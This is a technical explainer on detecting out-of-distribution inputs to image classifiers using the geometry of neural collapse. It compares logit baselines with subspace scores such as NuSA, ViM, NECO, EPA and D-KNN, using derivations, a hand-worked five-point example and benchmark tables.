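# Out-of-distribution detection from the geometry of collapsed last-layer features

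## What is being detected, and what neural collapse does to last-layer features

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model is of a kind absent from its training data. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. An input from those classes and from the same source of data is in-distribution (ID), and any other input is OOD. In most experiments, the OOD inputs come from classes outside the list, such as a photograph of a car given to an animal classifier. One family of detectors relies on a pattern in the network's last internal layer called neural collapse. Late in training, the activations for each class tend to gather around one point, and these points tend to spread out as evenly as they can.

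A classifier needs a separate detector because its output has no option for "none of these". The network computes one number per class, the logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit, so a network trained on ten kinds of animal will label a car, a house number or a screen of static as one of the ten. The softmax function, the usual final step, converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. These look like probabilities, but they cover only the known classes. *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) starts from the premise that a classifier cannot make meaningful predictions for classes absent from its training. The largest softmax value, the network's confidence, also does not reliably drop for unfamiliar inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks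 and Gimpel, 2016), a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

An input can also differ from the training data in appearance while still belonging to a known class. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark suite for OOD detection, count a blurred photograph of a dog as ID because "dog" is still one of the known classes. They call tests that include such images in the ID set full-spectrum detection, and found this setting a significant challenge for every approach they examined. The experiments on neural collapse mostly use the easier standard setting, in which ID test images come from the same source as the training images.

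### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector computes an additional number for each input x, a score S(x), and compares it with a threshold τ. It accepts x as ID if S(x) ≥ τ and flags it as OOD otherwise, so a higher score means a more familiar input. Some authors use the opposite sign, which only reverses the inequality. A post-hoc detector computes its score from an already trained network without retraining it, so the classifier's accuracy on its own classes doesn't change.

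Whoever deploys a detector has plenty of ID data but usually no sample of the OOD inputs to come. They therefore set τ from the ID side, commonly at the value that 95% of ID inputs reach. FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector then wrongly accepts, so lower is better. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD one:

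AUROC = P( S(x_ID) > S(x_OOD) )

AUROC is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation. It depends only on the order of the scores, so taking their logarithm, or applying any other increasing function, leaves it unchanged.

FPR95 and AUROC can disagree. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) compared its energy score with softmax confidence on a ten-class image classifier, using photographs of textures as the OOD set. The energy score improved FPR95 from 59.3% to 52.8% but worsened AUROC from 88.5% to 85.2%. It misclassified fewer textures as in-distribution at the FPR95 threshold, but ranked random pairs of an in-distribution image and a texture correctly less often.

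FPR95 is defined in two ways. Liu and colleagues treat ID inputs as the positive class, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. Figures from the two conventions are not comparable. AUROC is the same under both, because swapping the positive class and flipping the sign of the score leaves the probability unchanged.

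Neither AUROC nor FPR95 gives the share of flagged inputs that are actually OOD. Suppose that 10 inputs in 1,000 are OOD and FPR95 is 33%, about what Liu and colleagues got on average. The detector flags about 7 of the 10 OOD inputs and about 50 of the 990 ID ones, so roughly one flagged input in eight is OOD. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input is much rarer than the other, so they also reported precision-recall figures.

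### The test sets

A benchmark pairs the classifier's own test images with images from elsewhere. Near-OOD images resemble the training classes (another bird species, for a classifier of birds) and far-OOD images do not (house numbers, for a classifier of animals). *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark suite, drew the line slightly differently: near-OOD sets differ from the ID data only in class, and far-OOD sets also differ obviously in the style or domain of the images. These are the sets that matter most for detectors built on last-layer geometry:

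- CIFAR-10: 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, among them airplane, bird and truck, with 50,000 of them for training.
- CIFAR-100: the same number of photographs spread over 100 classes; near-OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the other way round.
- SVHN: photographs of house numbers, far-OOD for both CIFAR sets.
- ImageNet (in full, ImageNet-1K): 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual large-scale ID set.
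- SSB-hard: 49,000 images in 980 classes from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, none of them among ImageNet's 1,000; near-OOD for ImageNet.
- NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"): 5,879 images in 64 classes, near-OOD for ImageNet.
- iNaturalist: 10,000 photographs in 110 plant classes absent from ImageNet, as *NegRefine* (2025) describes the set; far-OOD for ImageNet.

SSB-hard comes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) proposed to isolate a change of class from low-level differences between images. NINCO was built to avoid penalizing detectors for correctly accepting supposedly OOD images that contain an object from an ID class. For *In or Out?* (2023), which introduced NINCO, people checked every image in the dataset for ImageNet objects. They also checked samples of 400 images from each of eleven existing OOD test sets, and only 2,715 of those images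 passed. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) includes both SSB-hard and NINCO, along with iNaturalist, in its test data.

The labels near and far call for some caution. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues assigned them by image content. For ImageNet, whose thousand classes are so varied that semantic distance is hard to define, they assigned them by how well existing detectors performed on each set. A gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of how the sets were labelled. More than half of the classes in NINCO, a near set, consist of photographs from the iNaturalist website, which is also the source of the best-known far set. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measured distances between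 datasets with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. SVHN fell in their middle group for the CIFAR classifiers, not the far one.

### Features, class means and NC1 to NC4

A classifier has two parts. The encoder, which is almost the whole network, turns an input into a vector h of D activations, the feature. The final linear layer then computes the logit of class c as

z_c = w_c · h + b_c

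where w_c is a weight vector with D entries and b_c is a single number, the bias. The class mean μ_c is the average feature of the training inputs in class c. The global mean μ_G is the average over all classes. Subtracting it gives the centred feature h − μ_G, and centring matters because the regularities below hold for directions measured from the global mean and not from the origin.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described these regularities in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, after measuring three network architectures on seven standard datasets. The terminal phase starts when the network first classifies every training example correctly and continues while the training loss falls towards zero. Four things happen together in this phase.

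- NC1, variability collapse. The within-class covariance Σ_W, which is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over the training data, tends to 0. Each training feature moves to its class mean.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex. The lengths ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ become equal across classes, and the cosine between any two different centred class means tends to −1/(C−1), where C is the number of classes.
- NC3, self-duality. The weights line up with the means: w_c/‖w_c‖ − (μ_c − μ_G)/‖μ_c − μ_G‖ tends to 0.
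- NC4, nearest-mean prediction. The class with the largest logit becomes the class whose mean is closest to h in ordinary distance.

The usual measure of NC1 is Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the global mean and † marks a pseudoinverse. *NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an inverse signal-to-noise ratio, with the spread within classes as the noise and the spread between classes as the signal. A value near zero means the clusters are tight relative to the gaps between them.

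NC4 follows almost entirely from NC2 and NC3. The squared distance from the centred feature g to the centred class mean m_c is ‖g‖² − 2 g·m_c + ‖m_c‖². ‖g‖² is the same for every class, and by NC2 so is ‖m_c‖², so the nearest mean is the one with the largest g·m_c. If the weights are proportional to the m_c, with a common factor, and the biases offset the effect of the global mean, that class also has the largest logit.

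The neural collapse properties NC1 to NC4 describe a network only on its training data, so a detector built on them must also assume that OOD features do not fall into the same arrangement. This assumption fails when a network maps OOD inputs onto the features of ID inputs, and no score computed from the features can then tell the two apart. This failure is called feature collapse, which is different from neural collapse despite the similar name.

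### Why the cosine is −1/(C−1)

The value in NC2 is the most negative one that C equally spread directions can reach, and a short calculation proves it. Take any C vectors u_1, …, u_C of length 1 and add them up. The squared length of the sum cannot be negative. Expanding it gives C terms of the form u_c·u_c, each equal to 1, and C(C−1) cross terms, each the cosine between two different vectors. With a for the average of those cosines,

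0 ≤ ‖u_1 + … + u_C‖² = C + C(C−1)·a

and therefore a ≥ −1/(C−1). The largest cosine in the set is at least the average, so no arrangement can push every pair further apart than this. Equality holds exactly when the vectors sum to zero. Centred class means do sum to zero when the classes are equally large, because centring subtracts their average. Once the means have equal lengths and equal angles, the cosine has no other value left to take.

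The arrangement that attains the bound is the simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short. Two classes point in opposite directions (cosine −1). Three point to the corners of a triangle, 120 degrees apart (cosine −1/2), and four point to the corners of a tetrahedron. For ten classes the cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees, and for ImageNet's thousand classes it is about −0.001, which is practically a right angle.

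A simplex also requires a feature space with at least C−1 dimensions. To see why, suppose some combination a_1 u_1 + … + a_C u_C is zero, and take its dot product with u_k. The result is a_k − (sum of the other coefficients)/(C−1) = 0, which rearranges to a_k = (sum of all coefficients)/C. Every coefficient is then the same, so the only linear relation among the vectors is that they add up to zero, and they span exactly C−1 dimensions. A ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, has 512-dimensional features, and the class means of a fully collapsed CIFAR-10 version would span 9 of those dimensions. A ViT-B vision transformer has 768-dimensional features, too few for the 999 dimensions that an exact simplex for ImageNet would need.

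### How far real networks collapse

The networks people use tend toward collapse but rarely reach it completely, since that takes special conditions, above all prolonged training. Liu and Qin point out that the tendency is visible much earlier. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, centred ID features were consistently closer in angle to the weight vector of their predicted class than SVHN features were, well before training ended. They describe the clustering of an ImageNet ResNet-50 as less pronounced.

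A detector scores new inputs, not the training set, so it matters whether collapse extends to them. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained several architectures on five small image datasets, continuing past zero training error until the loss fell below 0.00001. For both the training and test sets, they divided the spread within classes by the spread between class means. On the training set this ratio usually approached zero, but some of it remained on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 (another small photograph collection). On the test set it did not become negligible in any setting. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising the number of training images from 12,500 to 50,000 made the test clusters tighter and the training clusters looser, so the training ratio is a poor guide to the test ratio.

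They also argue that exact collapse on test data is close to impossible, because their definition requires it to hold for a training set of any size. A network trained on ten images would have to place every new image at the point of its correct class, which would give a perfect classifier from ten examples.

AIhub's *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), an interview on follow-up work to the original discovery, reports instead that collapse does occur on test data "but at a much slower rate". The two accounts seem to differ partly in how they define collapse. Hui and colleagues use the word only for the limit, and test features can keep drawing together for a long time without ever getting near a point. They also acknowledge that they measured after finite training. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* concludes that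 inspection of real feature layers does not support the collapse hypothesis. That is probably too strong for training data, where Hui and colleagues replicated the effect in most of their experiments, but it is a fair description of test inputs.

Another condition is balanced classes. When some classes have far fewer examples than others, the weight vectors of the small classes collapse together instead of spreading out, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note. They sensibly, it seems, treat the degree of collapse as something to measure in each network, using eight quantities that cover NC1 to NC3. In practice, ID features form a cloud around each class mean, tighter in some networks than in others, and the means form only a rough simplex.

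### What the logit scores already measure

The oldest post-hoc detectors ignore features and use only the logits z_1, …, z_C. They are the baselines that any geometric detector has to beat. With z_max for the largest logit, and log for the natural logarithm, the common ones are:

- Softmax confidence, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel: e^(z_max) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j.
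- Max logit: z_max itself.
- Energy: E = −log of the sum of e^(z_j). ID inputs tend to have lower energy, so the score is −E.

The logarithm of softmax confidence is z_max − (−E), the max logit minus the energy score, so any shift common to both scores cancels. For example, adding 5 to every logit raises both scores by 5 and leaves the softmax unchanged. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on images of plant disease, also notes that softmax normalises away the absolute size of the logits, while energy keeps it. Max logit and energy stay close to each other, since −E always lies between z_max and z_max + log C.

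Softmax confidence ignores the absolute size of the logits, so it can miss differences between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network gave a confidence of 1.0 to an image from its own classes and 0.99 to a house number, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Similar classes cause a second problem. If two of three classes are nearly identical dog breeds, a clear photograph of such a dog might get logits (12, 12, 0) and an unfamiliar object (3, 0, 0). Softmax confidence is then 50% for the dog and 91% for the object, which is the wrong order, while the max logit ranks them correctly, with 12 for the dog and 3 for the object.

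Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed max logit for this reason. On CIFAR-10, with its ten distinct classes, it barely mattered (average AUROC 90.2% against 90.1%). With 365 classes of scenes as the ID data, the average rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. Zhang and colleagues later ran all three baselines under one protocol, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and got these AUROC values in percent:

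| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Max logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |

Keeping the size of the logits helps detect far-OOD images on ImageNet but makes almost no difference for near-OOD ones. On CIFAR-100, softmax confidence did slightly worse on the far group (77.8%) than on the near group (80.3%), which is another reason not to read too much into the grouping. These results are from 2023, on convolutional networks, and are now dated. In newer tests by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, scores based on the margin between classes still led on near-OOD inputs for convolutional networks, but for fine-tuned vision transformers the best scores were mostly those that compare a feature with its reconstruction from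 a few main directions.

Logits are themselves geometric quantities. Leaving out the bias, the logit of class c is a dot product, and so

z_c − b_c = w_c · h = ‖w_c‖ × ‖h‖ × cos(w_c, h)

The dot product of a class weight and a feature is the weight's length times the feature norm ‖h‖ (the length of the feature vector) times their alignment. A large logit can therefore come from close alignment or just from a long feature, and the logit alone isn't enough to tell which. Softmax confidence also grows with feature length. For example, suppose there are three classes with weights of length 1 in a simplex and no biases, and a feature points exactly along one of the weights. Its confidence is 69% at length 1 and 99.9% at length 5. This helps explain how networks can be almost certain about inputs far from anything in their training data.

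Any part of h that is perpendicular to every weight vector contributes zero to each dot product, so it does not affect the logits. Detectors that draw on neural collapse measure the part of h outside the span of the class means, the angle between h and the predicted class, or the length of h, sometimes in combination.

### A five-point example

A case small enough to check by hand allows a direct comparison of such scores. Features have three dimensions, there are three classes, the global mean is zero and so are the biases. The class means are

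μ_1 = (10, 0, 0), μ_2 = (−5, 8.66, 0), μ_3 = (−5, −8.66, 0)

Each class mean has length 10, and the cosine between any two is −50/100 = −1/2. This equals −1/(C−1) for C = 3, so the means form a simplex in the plane of the first two coordinates. The weights are the same vectors scaled to length 1, as NC3 requires: (1, 0, 0), (−0.5, 0.866, 0) and (−0.5, −0.866, 0). One ID input and four OOD inputs have the following features.

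| Input | Feature | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (9, 1, 0.5) | ID |
| B | (1, 0.2, 0.3) | OOD |
| C | (3, 1, 8) | OOD |
| D | (4, 6.93, 0) | OOD |
| E | (8.8, 1.2, 0.4) | OOD |

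## The part of a feature outside the subspace of class means

Input C in the table above has the feature (3, 1, 8), and all three weight vectors have a zero in the third place. Its logits would be exactly the same if the feature were (3, 1, 0) or (3, 1, 800). Every feature splits in this way into two perpendicular parts,

h = h_∥ + h_⊥

where h_∥ lies in the space that the weight vectors span and h_⊥ is perpendicular to every one of them. Only h_∥ affects the logits. The possible values of h_⊥ form the null space of the weights, which has at least D − C dimensions for C classes and D activations. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 that is at least 502 of 512 dimensions, so softmax confidence, max logit and energy all depend on a small part of what the encoder computes.

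NC3 implies that the weights and the centred class means span the same space, and the ID features of a collapsed network lie almost entirely inside it. An OOD feature may not, because training never pushed it there. Several detectors use this difference.

### NuSA

Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, proposed an early score of this kind, NuSA. They illustrated the problem with an image to which they added heavy noise from the null space. A person would dismiss the result as corrupted, but the network's output stayed the same. NuSA is the share of the feature's length that lies in h_∥:

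NuSA = ‖h_∥‖ / ‖h‖

The score is the cosine of the angle between the feature and the span of the weights. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a low value suggests an outlier.

Besides using the ratio to detect out-of-distribution inputs, Cook and colleagues added it, summed over the fully connected layers, to the training loss. Their account of this step is hard to reconcile with how they flag inputs at test time. Minimising the added term should push training features into the null space, and they do write that they want to maximise that projection. But at test time they flag inputs with a large projection into the null space. Later papers mostly use the ratio only as a post-hoc score.

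In a small experiment, they trained a one-hidden-layer classifier on features from a WideResNet (a convolutional network) for some of the CIFAR-10 classes and used the remaining classes as outliers. With five known classes, averaged over all 252 ways of choosing them, NuSA beat several dedicated outlier detectors but did worse than three that compare an input with training points, including nearest-neighbour distance. The WideResNet had been trained on all ten classes, so the outlier classes had already shaped the features, which probably made the task easier.

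### ViM

The null space depends only on the weights. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the training features to locate the ID region. It applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors extends furthest. The method has four steps.

1. Move the origin of the feature space to o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b, where W holds the weight vectors as columns, b holds the biases and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse. Measured from o, the logits need no bias term.
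2. Run PCA on the training features and keep the first few directions as the principal subspace.
3. For a new input, compute the residual r, the length of the part of the feature outside that subspace.
4. Multiply r by a constant α and append the result to the logits, as if it belonged to an extra class called "OOD". The ViM score is the softmax probability of this extra class.

The constant α puts the residual on the same scale as the logits. It is the sum of the max logits over a sample of training inputs divided by the sum of their residuals, so the extra logit is on average as large as the largest real one. A high ViM score indicates an unfamiliar input, the reverse of the convention used so far.

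The score has a simpler equivalent. If S is the sum of e^(z_j) over the real classes, then ViM = e^(αr)/(S + e^(αr)). Applying the increasing function −log(1/x − 1) leaves the ranking unchanged and gives

αr − log S

ViM ranks inputs by the scaled residual minus the energy score, so it adds the residual, which the energy score does not measure. A large residual and small logits both raise this difference.

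Wang and colleagues tested the score on BiT, a large ResNet variant trained on ImageNet. Their averages cover four OOD sets: Textures, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O (a hand-checked set that they built) and ImageNet-O (images selected because they fool detectors). The AUROC values in percent were:

| Score | Textures | iNaturalist | Average of four sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | 81.1 | 84.5 | 78.5 |
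| Residual alone | 97.7 | 76.8 | 84.1 |
| ViM | 98.9 | 89.3 | 90.9 |

The residual alone detects textures very well but iNaturalist poorly. The average residual was 8.16 for textures and 4.65 for iNaturalist, the smallest of the four sets. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result on iNaturalist to the residual measuring only how far a feature lies from the ID region as a whole, not which class it resembles. ViM does much better than the residual alone on iNaturalist but still ranked only third there, and they list OOD sets with small residuals as a limitation of the method.

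The definition of α also requires collapse to be incomplete. If every training feature lay exactly inside the principal subspace, the training residuals would all be zero, and so would the denominator of α. In practice, training leaves small residuals, and ViM uses them to set α.

### NECO

NECO, the method of Ben Ammar and colleagues, measures the part of the feature inside the subspace. It has three steps.

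1. Run PCA on the training features and put the first d directions into the columns of a matrix P.
2. Project the new feature onto them and divide the length of the projection by the length of the whole feature: ‖Pᵀh‖ / ‖h‖.
3. Multiply this ratio by the max logit.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe the third step as optional. Without it, NECO is closely related to the residual. The projection and the residual are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the ratio equals √(1 − r²/‖h‖²) if both use the same origin and the same directions. The ratio therefore depends only on the size of the residual relative to the length of the feature. It has the same form as NuSA, with PCA in place of the weights.

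Ben Ammar and colleagues base the method on a fifth property of neural collapse, which they call NC5 or ID/OOD orthogonality. As training goes on, the mean feature of the OOD data becomes perpendicular to every class mean:

cos(μ_c, μ_OOD) → 0 for every class c

They tracked the average size of these cosines in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and SVHN as OOD data. The average was low in both networks and lower in the transformer. When they fine-tuned a transformer on ImageNet, the average started at 0.2 or less and fell only slightly. They attribute this to earlier pretraining on the much larger ImageNet-21K, which suggests that most of the orthogonality in this network was present before fine-tuning.

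The NECO theorem assumes a network that satisfies NC1, NC2 and NC5. For such a network and some number of components d much smaller than D, the NECO ratio is 0 for the OOD mean and nonzero for every nonzero ID feature.

The printed proof wrongly treats the class means as an orthogonal basis, which NC1 and NC2 do not imply. It also relies on a false lemma that PCA projection keeps perpendicular vectors perpendicular. For example, (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) are perpendicular, but projecting them onto the plane of the first two coordinates gives (1, 0) both times. The result for the mean still holds and has a shorter proof. Under NC1 the leading principal components lie in the span of the class means. A vector perpendicular to every class mean is perpendicular to that span, so its projection is zero.

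The more serious problem is that the theorem concerns the OOD mean, but a detector has to classify one input at a time. Suppose three OOD inputs in the five-point example have the features (10, 0, 1), (−5, 8.66, 1) and (−5, −8.66, 1). Their mean is (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to all three class means, so NC5 holds exactly and the mean has a NECO ratio of 0. But each input has a ratio of 0.995, so the detector would classify all three as ID.

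Ben Ammar and colleagues concede in a remark that the theorem does not give a ratio of 0 for each OOD input, so they add the hypothesis that the OOD data form one more cluster at equal angles to the ID clusters. They support this partly by measuring the angles between class means with all the OOD data counted as one extra class, but this again describes only the mean of the OOD features. Their plots of individual features are more relevant, and show the OOD points gathered around the origin. However, the plots cover only two principal components, and a feature can land near the origin simply because its norm is small. *BootOOD* (2025), which trains a separate detection head, counts NECO among the methods that rely on strong assumptions about the angle between ID and OOD features.

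### The scores on the five points

In the example the principal subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates, so the residual is the size of the third coordinate.

| Input | Residual | NECO ratio | Max logit | Ratio × max logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (ID) | 0.5 | 0.998 | 9.0 | 8.99 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.959 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| C | 8 | 0.368 | 3.0 | 1.10 |
| D | 0 | 1.000 | 4.0 | 4.00 |
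| E | 0.4 | 0.999 | 8.8 | 8.79 |

The residual and the ratio detect only C. B has a smaller residual than A, the ID input, because its feature is short. B's ratio is slightly low, but an ID feature as long as A with a residual of about 2.6 would have the same ratio, so a threshold that allows for ordinary variation would accept B. D lies in the plane, midway between two class means, so its ratio is perfect. E is a case of feature collapse, and no score in the table separates it clearly from A.

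B and D are much lower after multiplying by the max logit, but the max logit alone accounts for this. The ratio makes a substantial difference only for C, which drops from 3.0 to 1.10.

For ViM, suppose A is typical of the training data, so α = 9/0.5 = 18. The simplified score αr − log S is then about 0 for A, 4.0 for B, 141 for C, −4.7 for D and −1.6 for E. ViM detects B and C as OOD, but it scores D as more ID-like than the ID input A, because a residual of zero counts as strong evidence of being ID.

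### What the max logit contributes on ImageNet

Ben Ammar and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 (a ViT-B with 16-by-16-pixel image patches) pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet. They averaged the results over five OOD sets: ImageNet-O, Textures, iNaturalist, and the scene datasets SUN and Places365.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max logit | 92.99 | 33.13 |
| ViM | 93.56 | 29.46 |
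| NECO ratio alone | 91.51 | 33.77 |
| NECO with max logit | 94.05 | 27.51 |

The full score was the best of the fourteen in the paper's comparison on both measures. The ratio alone, the part that comes from neural collapse, did worse than the max logit alone. Its AUROC was 99.5% on iNaturalist but only 85.9% on Places365, where max logit reached 90.1%. Since the product beats both factors on average, each must contain information that the other lacks.

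The theory is hard to apply to ViT-B, whose features have too few dimensions for an exact ImageNet simplex. The thousand class means will in general span all 768 dimensions, so projecting onto their subspace makes every residual zero and every NECO ratio 1. NECO works on this network only because it keeps fewer components, between 140 and 490 in these tests. It then measures the share of a feature in the directions where ID features extend furthest, which is not quite what the theorem is about.

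Ben Ammar and colleagues attribute the weakness of the bare ratio to this shortage of dimensions, and say that the max logit supplies class information and a suitable scale. But in their own results, the ratio alone reached an average AUROC of only 71.9% on a ResNet-50, whose 2,048-dimensional features have enough dimensions for the simplex. Multiplying by the max logit raised that to 78.9%. The shortage of dimensions therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the features of a ResNet-50 are also less tightly clustered than the theory assumes.

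Algebra suggests another reason. Leaving out biases, the max logit is ‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos(w, h), where w is the weight vector of the predicted class. Multiplying it by the NECO ratio cancels ‖h‖ and leaves

‖w‖ × ‖Pᵀh‖ × cos(w, h)

The max logit is the length of the projected feature times its alignment with the predicted class, up to a factor of the weight's length. The ratio alone omits both the projected feature's length and its alignment, and the max logit restores them.

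The margin over ViM, about half a point of AUROC and two points of FPR95, should also be discounted because Ben Ammar and colleagues chose d separately for each OOD test set, taking the value with the lowest FPR95 on that set (140 for ImageNet-O, 270 for Textures, 490 for iNaturalist). For ViM they used the dimension that Wang and colleagues had recommended. Tuning d this way is impossible in deployment, where the OOD inputs are unknown in advance. Ben Ammar and colleagues report that performance is fairly stable once d is large enough, and suggest keeping enough components to explain 90% of the variance of the training features.

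These results date from 2023, and NECO has not done as well in every later test. In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested it on an ImageNet ResNet-50 against seven OOD sets, where it averaged 75.0% AUROC and 68.8% FPR95. The plain energy score did better, averaging 80.5% and 64.1%.

### EPA

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EPA*, start from the principal angle θ between a feature and the ID subspace:

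θ = arccos( ‖Pᵀh‖ / ‖h‖ )

Since arccos is decreasing, θ ranks inputs exactly as the bare NECO ratio does if both use the same origin and d. EPA (entropy-enhanced principal angle) differs from NECO in that it measures features from the ViM origin o and brings in the classifier's output through the entropy of the softmax probabilities. This entropy, H = −Σ p_i log p_i, is low when the probability is concentrated on one class. The score is βθ + H, and a high value means OOD. The constant β is the largest entropy in a sample of the training set divided by the smallest angle in that sample. Both are extreme values, so a single odd training image could shift β considerably.

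To justify the new origin o, Zhang, Chen and colleagues derive from NC3 and NC4 that the vector from o to the global mean is perpendicular to the plane of the class means. ID features are therefore longer when measured from o. As long as the principal subspace includes this perpendicular direction, a deviation of the same size from the subspace corresponds to a smaller angle, so ID inputs lie closer to the subspace.

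Averaged over three ImageNet networks and four OOD sets, the angle alone reached an AUROC of 90.9%, the entropy alone 82.5% and the combination 92.7%. With the global mean as its origin, the combination reached only 90.4%. The choice of origin thus mattered slightly more than adding the entropy, and it may explain some of the differences between published subspace scores. EPA also had a higher average AUROC than ViM on each of the three networks, for example 91.0% against 89.2% on a ResNet-50d, a modified ResNet-50.

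The paper's title calls EPA robust, by which Zhang, Chen and colleagues mean that it performs steadily across networks, OOD sets and levels of image corruption. To test corruption, they treated blurred and digitally degraded ImageNet images as OOD, and EPA had the highest AUROC at all five severity levels. Under the full-spectrum convention, such images count as ID, so flagging them as OOD would be an error. The researchers did not test images altered to evade the detector.

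### Whether collapse hides simple images

Peng and colleagues argue that neural collapse makes unusual residuals harder for some detectors to pick up, even though it shrinks the residuals of ID inputs and so should make unusual ones stand out. In a WideResNet, they found that the variance of the features inside the principal subspace was 28 times the variance outside it on CIFAR-10 and 490 times on CIFAR-100. A detector that uses plain distance to the nearest training features then depends almost entirely on the principal directions. Suppose that neighbouring ID features are about 1 apart inside the subspace and 0.05 outside it. An OOD input displaced by 0.5 outside the subspace is ten times further out than normal, but its distance to the nearest neighbour rises only from 1 to √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12.

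Peng and colleagues call this dominance of the principal directions semantic hegemony. They say it causes a "simplicity paradox", in which detectors that separate similar-looking objects fail on handwritten digits or noise. Their method to fix this, D-KNN, scales every feature to length 1 and splits it into a principal and a residual part. It adds the global mean back to each part, rescales again and measures the distance to the k-th nearest training feature. It then standardizes each distance with the ID mean and standard deviation and averages the two results. Dividing by the standard deviation is the important step because the ID spread in the residual part is small, so a slight deviation there becomes a large number.

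Their headline result is for a CIFAR-100 network given MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. D-KNN cut the FPR95 of ordinary nearest-neighbour distance from 31.3% to 2.3%. The paper's full results make this look much less general. These are the FPR95 values, in percent, for MNIST on three CIFAR-100 networks:

| Network | Energy | ViM | Nearest neighbour | D-KNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.01 | 97.0 | 31.3 | 2.3 |
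| ResNet-18 | 19.1 | 96.9 | 83.5 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet-101 | 62.9 | 41.5 | 1.6 | 5.5 |

D-KNN is not the best method on any of the three. On the WideResNet, the energy score, a baseline from 2020, separates the digits almost perfectly, and on the DenseNet, ordinary nearest-neighbour distance does better than D-KNN. The digits are therefore hard for particular combinations of score and network, not for post-hoc detection in general.

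ViM failed on the WideResNet even though energy alone was nearly perfect. ViM adds a residual term to energy, so that term must have caused the failure. The digits may have short features, which would explain this. Like input B, they would then have smaller residuals than ID inputs, so the residual term would make them look in-distribution. D-KNN avoids this effect by first scaling every feature to length 1. Peng and colleagues do not test this explanation.

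Their second headline figure, an improvement in AUROC from 79.7% to 94.9% on images with Gaussian noise, compares D-KNN with softmax confidence. D-KNN modifies ordinary nearest-neighbour distance, which reached 93.4%, so its gain over that method is 1.5 points. The averages over seven OOD sets give a better idea of its value. D-KNN lowered the average FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance from 36.8% to 26.7% on the CIFAR-100 WideResNet and from 57.1% to 54.6% on ImageNet. On ImageNet it had the best AUROC (85.2%), but ReAct, which clips unusually large activations, had a slightly lower FPR95 (53.6%).

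Peng and colleagues also prove that D-KNN's error vanishes as collapse becomes complete, assuming that the gap between ID and OOD scores stays above some fixed size while the ID spread shrinks to zero. This assumption is doubtful, since training may also shrink the residuals of OOD inputs. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, argue that this happens when all the training images share one visual domain, such as tissue slides or satellite pictures. Features of the domain do not help tell the classes apart, so training puts little pressure on the network to preserve them. If both ID and OOD residuals become small, rescaling has little to amplify.

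Their measurements show that some signal remains. They trained a ResNet-50 on eight such datasets, and the average residual of the OOD inputs still exceeded that of the ID inputs in 38 of 40 data splits. To strengthen the signal, they retrained the network to reproduce some of the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, after removing the directions that separate the classes. This cut ViM's FPR95 on images from other domains by 10.8 percentage points on average. Retraining means the method is no longer post-hoc, but the improvement suggests that the encoder had lost information that a better score could not recover.

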